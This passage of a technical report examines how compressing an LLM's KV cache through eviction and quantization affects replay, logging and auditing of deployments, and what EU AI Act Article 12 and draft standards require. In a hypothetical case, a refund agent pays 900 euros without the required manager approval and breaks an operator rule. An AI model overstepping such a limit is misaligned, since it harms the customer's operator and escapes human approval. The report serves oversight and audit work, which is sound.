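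In *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, Karim (2026) replaces floating-point numbers with integers and reports identical results on two types of processor. Karim claims no speed advantage and leaves protection against a dishonest server to future work.

### What a log would have to record

If a provider delivers text from a compressed cache, an accurate replay needs more than the transcript. The provider should log the eviction rule, its budget, how many recent or initial tokens it protects, and how it numbers the remaining positions. For quantization, the provider should log the number format, the method for setting scales, and any layers or tokens left at full precision. The software version and accelerator also matter, because different versions of H2O rank tokens differently and the FP8 fault on Hopper accelerators came from the addition, not from the stored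 entries.

These settings take very little space and rarely change. They are nearly enough to check how a response was computed with a quantized cache, because a verifier can recompute the keys and values from the text and round them in the same way.

Eviction is harder to reconstruct from settings alone. Under H2O or SnapKV, if two tokens have almost the same attention score, rounding noise can change which one the server deletes. Every later calculation then differs slightly, which may change further deletions. Recording which entries the server kept is safer. VeriCache's software already keeps a list of the deleted positions for each layer and head, so the information exists while the server is running.

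In Llama 3.1 8B, each token has 256 separate cache entries (32 layers × 8 KV heads). If the server evicts tokens once, after reading the prompt, one bit per entry is enough to record whether the entry survived. That is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, per token. If the server deletes tokens continuously, the log also needs the step at which it deleted each entry. A step number of 4 bytes per entry adds up to 1,024 bytes, or 1 KiB, per token. The totals for a context of 131,072 tokens are:

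| Eviction method | What the log records | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window with attention sinks | Number of sinks and window length | A few bytes |
| One selection for the whole cache, made once | 1 bit per token | 16 KiB |
| Separate selection for each head, made once | 32 bytes per token | 4 MiB |
| Separate selection for each head, made continuously | 1 KiB per token | 128 MiB |

The full cache for the same context takes 16 GiB, so even the largest of these logs is less than 1 percent of its size. That log is still much larger than the text, which takes about half a megabyte. A provider with millions of conversations might keep such logs only for a random sample or for high-risk uses, or delete them after a few weeks.

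A verifier that knew the step at which the server deleted each entry could replay the conversation in a single pass. In each head, a token could attend to an earlier one only if the server hadn't yet deleted the earlier token's entry. In the toy H2O example, "reply", "yet" and the full stop could attend to "do not", but "Draft" couldn't. The replay would also reproduce any traces of "do not" in the surviving entries. If the server renumbered positions after each deletion, the replay would have to do the same.

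Attention maps from this kind of replay would describe the original computation much better than maps from a full-cache replay, though rounding noise would remain. The provider could still falsify the log. If the provider had also saved activation fingerprints, the verifier could check whether a replay with the logged deletions matched them better than a full-cache replay did.

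## What a transcript can still show an auditor

Without a record of what the server deleted or rounded, an auditor has only the transcript. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the audit. Auditors use transcripts to establish what was said, show what the model could have read, explain why it acted as it did, and predict how it will act.

### Four uses of a transcript

Neither eviction nor quantization changes the transcript, so an auditor can still use it to establish that an operator gave an instruction, that a tool returned a particular result, or that the model disclosed a password.

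If the server only quantized the cache, the transcript is a fair guide to what the model could have read, because every token still has a cache entry, though rounding may have blurred some details. If the server evicted entries, the transcript still contains everything the model could have read, except hidden inputs such as an omitted system message, but the model may have been unable to attend to much of it.

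An auditor can still use the transcript to rule out what an agent read in the conversation. If an agent names a customer's bank, and no message or tool result mentions the bank, the agent didn't read the name there. Showing that the model still had access to something in the transcript takes more evidence, which the output sometimes provides. If the agent correctly repeats a nine-digit order number from 40,000 tokens back, and nobody has mentioned it since, the cache must still have held that number in some form, though the server could have deleted the sentence next to it.

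Explaining why a model acted is difficult even with a full cache, since models sometimes leave their real reasons out of their written reasoning. Eviction makes it harder because the model may not have been able to attend to everything in the transcript when it acted. Quantization keeps the cached tokens available in approximate form, but adds rounding error as a possible cause of the action.

A test transcript predicts later behaviour only if the later settings are similar. For a quantized cache, the auditor has to match the number format and the rounding method. Averages may carry over to another format even when individual answers don't, as happened with Mistral 7B's refusals at 4 bits. With eviction, conversation length also matters, and server load may too. A model may follow a rule throughout a 2,000-token test and lose it long before the 40,000th token of a real session.

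### Does compression change much for an auditor?

An operator could argue that compressing the KV cache changes very little for an auditor. Compression adds no text, so every instruction, document and tool result that could have influenced the model is still in the log. If someone hid a malicious instruction in a web page that the agent read, the auditor can find it in the log.

A transcript can show an auditor which inputs were sent to a model, but the auditor also has to work out why the model broke an instruction. The transcript could be identical whether the model disregarded a safety rule it could attend to or the server had deleted that rule from the cache. In the first case, the model's training may be at fault, and the same thing could happen wherever the model runs. In the second, the problem may be limited to one operator's settings.

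The operator might reply that the customer suffers the same harm either way, and that the operator answers for the whole system, including its cache. That argument may be enough to decide who pays, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to retrain the model, or a regulator decide whether other companies using the model have the same problem.

An auditor who knows about eviction can also be too quick to blame a lost instruction. In the refusal-monitor tests by Chen and colleagues, the keyword filter's refusal rate fell even when the prompts contained no safety instructions.

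The operator can also argue that attention gives little weight to most tokens even in a full cache, so a transcript never showed which text the model used, and eviction mostly removes text that would have had little influence anyway. But with a full cache, the model can still attend to a long-unused rule when the rule finally applies. A transcript can't prove that a model used a rule, as the operator says, but an auditor who accuses a model of disregarding the rule needs to claim only that the model could have used it, and eviction undermines that claim.

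The operator's best option is probably to test the system as deployed. If the tests use the production cache, their failure rates already include any harm from compression, and nobody needs to know which entries were missing. For safety monitors, Chen and colleagues recommend auditing with the eviction rule, share of cache entries kept, context lengths and kinds of prompt that the operator uses in production, and scoring the same answers with several judges.

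It is often unclear whether a test matches the deployment. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) cites a survey by Pape and colleagues that identified 9,018 machine-learning papers that used locally run language models. Of the papers that released no code, only about 36 percent named the serving software. The survey also found that changing only the software, with the weights, prompts, precision and hardware held fixed, moved the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) by 8.9 percentage points. A test with the right weights can therefore still give the wrong refusal rate. The result doesn't measure the effect of cache compression, because some of the differences came from default settings and others from numerical drift.

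A mismatch between training and serving can also undo changes in a model's behaviour. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes small fine-tuning updates for a model whose serving software rounds queries, keys and values to FP8. In development runs on a smaller model, an update trained without this rounding lost more than half of its benefit once the model was served. The paper therefore treats the number formats used in serving as part of the shipped model. By the same reasoning, a safety case (a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough to release) based on refusal tests with a 16-bit cache supports a deployment with an FP8 cache much less strongly.

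Operators can fix these mismatches by testing with the right settings, at realistic lengths and under realistic load. But a test suite may never include the one instruction that matters late in a long session. Operators can't rely on the server to warn them when that happens, because under the usual eviction rules the harm done by deletions can't be calculated from the entries that remain. The server can still record that a deletion happened without measuring its effect.

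### A rule broken 40,000 tokens later

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle refunds. At token 2,000, the operator's instructions include the rule "Refunds above 500 euros need a manager's approval." At token 42,000, the agent pays a customer 900 euros without asking anyone. Its last written reasoning is "The claim is valid, so I'll issue the refund," which doesn't mention the rule. The table compares three ways the server might have stored the conversation.

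| Cache | What the violation shows | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The model didn't follow a rule that it could attend to | Further training, or a more prominent rule |
| Evicted | The model acted after the server had deleted the rule | Repeating the rule, exempting it from eviction, or a larger cache |
| 4-bit | The model didn't follow a rule that it could attend to in rounded form | Depends on whether a full cache gives the same result |

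With a full cache, the auditor can look for the cause in the model and the prompt, and can examine attention in a replay because the original run had the same cache entries available. The auditor can't tell from the log whether the model overlooked the rule or knowingly broke it. If the agent had written "approval would take too long", that would be good evidence that it knowingly broke the rule.

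For the evicted cache, suppose the server kept the first four tokens and the 8,188 most recent ones. The rule then left the window at about token 10,200. When the agent issued the refund, the window reached back only to about token 33,800, so the model had processed every token in it after the rule was gone, and none of them could attend to the rule directly. Information about the rule could have reached the refund decision only by passing from one window to the next, which would have taken at least five layers. The first four tokens contain no information about the rule because they came before it.

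The auditor should next search the last 8,000 or so tokens of the log for a restatement of the rule. As in the database maintenance example, eviction would be a weaker excuse if a restatement were still in the window. If there is none, the log contains no evidence that the model could still have known about the rule.

A rule such as H2O or SnapKV makes the finding less certain, because some heads may have kept the instruction while others dropped it, and part of the instruction may have survived without the rest. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of value-aware eviction, describe how a server that ranks tokens one by one can fill its budget with isolated high-scoring tokens and break up evidence that belongs together. Here it might keep "500 euros" and delete "manager's approval". They also found that when little of the cache is kept, most of the difference between two eviction rules comes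 from a small number of tokens near the cutoff. The auditor therefore may not be able to tell from the rule's name and budget whether this instruction survived.

For the agent with the 4-bit cache, the auditor can have the model continue the transcript 20 times with the original rounding and 20 times with a full cache. Both sets should start just before the agent's last reasoning, because after the words "so I'll issue the refund" the model would probably finish the sentence the same way with any cache. If the model asks for approval in 6 of the 20 continuations with the 4-bit cache and in 19 with the full one, rounding is a likely cause of the violation. If it usually issues the refund with both, rounding is a poor explanation, and the auditor can treat the case much like a violation under a full cache.

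To tell the three cases apart, the auditor needs a record of the cache settings used for this request. The record must include the number format and either the eviction rule with its budget or a statement that the server evicted nothing. If the server used H2O or SnapKV, the auditor also needs the list of deleted entries.

If the settings are missing, a record of the model's scores could help. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that a server save these scores each time the model chooses a token and give the user a cryptographic commitment to them, which stops the provider from altering them later. The paper estimates that this takes about 1 KB per token even for the largest open models. An auditor could replay the refund conversation with each suspected cache and see which replay's scores are closest to the saved ones. However, the proposal lets the provider delete the scores after a set time if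 nobody asks for an audit, so they might be gone before anyone notices the refund.

### What European rules ask providers to record

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring its operation. The article specifies minimum log contents, such as the times of use and the input data that led to a match, only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't mention inference settings or caches.

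An auditor could argue that deleting a safety instruction from the cache is an event relevant to identifying a risk, while an operator could call it routine memory management. No regulator appears to have settled the question. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging duty applies from December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2028 to products covered by Annex I. The refund agent would probably fall outside both groups.

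The technical detail will come from standards. A draft on AI system logging from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) lists what a log can include, such as "status snapshots" of memory usage, model state and similar conditions. It also lists external conditions such as user load, which would be useful if a server evicts tokens only when it is busy. These items are optional, and the list doesn't mention the KV cache.

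The draft requires operators to choose which events to log according to risk, and to explain and justify their criteria in the technical documentation. An auditor could therefore ask an operator who evicts tokens without logging the evictions to justify that choice.

According to a summary in *EU AI Act* (2025), by the technical association VDE, the draft standard requires logs to include error codes and messages, the handling of failures, and context such as timestamps and component identifiers. A log built mainly around errors would probably miss eviction, since a server that deletes cache entries is working as configured. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that neither this standard nor the European one that builds on it was final as of June 2026.

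*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* describes current practice as logging inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. It calls these logs insufficient for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight. Cache compression creates a different gap. An auditor of the refund agent could learn from these logs which model had run, but not whether the rule was still in its cache.

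The EU also has a voluntary code for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its introductory recitals say that risk assessment should consider the system architecture and the computing resources available at inference time, as far as developers can reasonably foresee them. One stated reason is that these can affect how well safety measures work. This wording is broad enough to cover a compressed cache, though it doesn't mention one. The code applies to model providers, so a company that only hosts someone else's open-weight model with a 4-bit cache may fall outside it.

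Another recital calls for documentation in advance because information about a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before anyone knows the incident has happened. Cache eviction causes this kind of loss because it deletes entries.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code also requires evaluations to draw out the model's full abilities and match its expected use. The examples include tools, prompt engineering and the amount of computation allowed at test time, but not the cache format. These two aims can require different caches. A compressed cache might hide a dangerous ability, so a capability test should normally use a full one, while a test of refusals should use the cache that users will get.

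### What researchers recommend

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) notes that published evaluations rarely report cache configuration and argues that they should. It proposes reporting the serving software and its version, the format of the weights, and whether the server reuses stored prefixes. The paper focuses on how reusing a prefix can slightly change an answer, and its list omits the number format of the KV cache and any eviction rule.

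Verma goes further and includes the cache's number format in a detailed record of each evaluation run, but the record has no field for an eviction rule. Verma recommends creating the record before the model starts, because one reconstructed afterwards may miss the setting that mattered. The book also distinguishes a manifest, which records versions and settings, from a replay bundle, which adds traces of the requests, batches and cache. In the refund case, a manifest with an eviction field would be enough unless the server used a rule like H2O. An auditor would then need something closer to a replay bundle.

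The values in such a record also have to be specific. Verma would reject a run whose model version is given only as "main", since that label can refer to different weights over time. Yet the book's sample record, though only an illustration, gives the cache format as "auto", which can mean different formats for different models. An auditor would need the format the server actually used.

Companies in regulated industries may already keep some of this evidence. *Inference Validation for Regulated AI* (2026) describes a process for choosing serving software under Part 11, the US rules on electronic records for drugs and medical devices. These rules require validated systems and time-stamped audit trails, and the process keeps a retrievable record of each comparison, its acceptance criteria and the result. But it tests performance and excludes answer quality, even though the paper notes that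 a quantized model can match the original's average accuracy and still change individual answers. A company could therefore fully document why it chose a faster configuration without having any evidence of how the change affected refusals.

One record for a whole deployment may not be enough either. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) explains that each worker (a running copy of the model) has its own cache format setting, and that a company may run copies with different weight precision side by side. If the workers share a cache, one may continue a conversation from keys and values that another computed. The serving engine can have details of how it produced its own entries, but the software that connects it to the shared cache can attach only the details it receives. For the refund agent, the log might then correctly identify the worker that issued the payment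 and its 16-bit cache, while the entries for the rule came from a worker with different settings.
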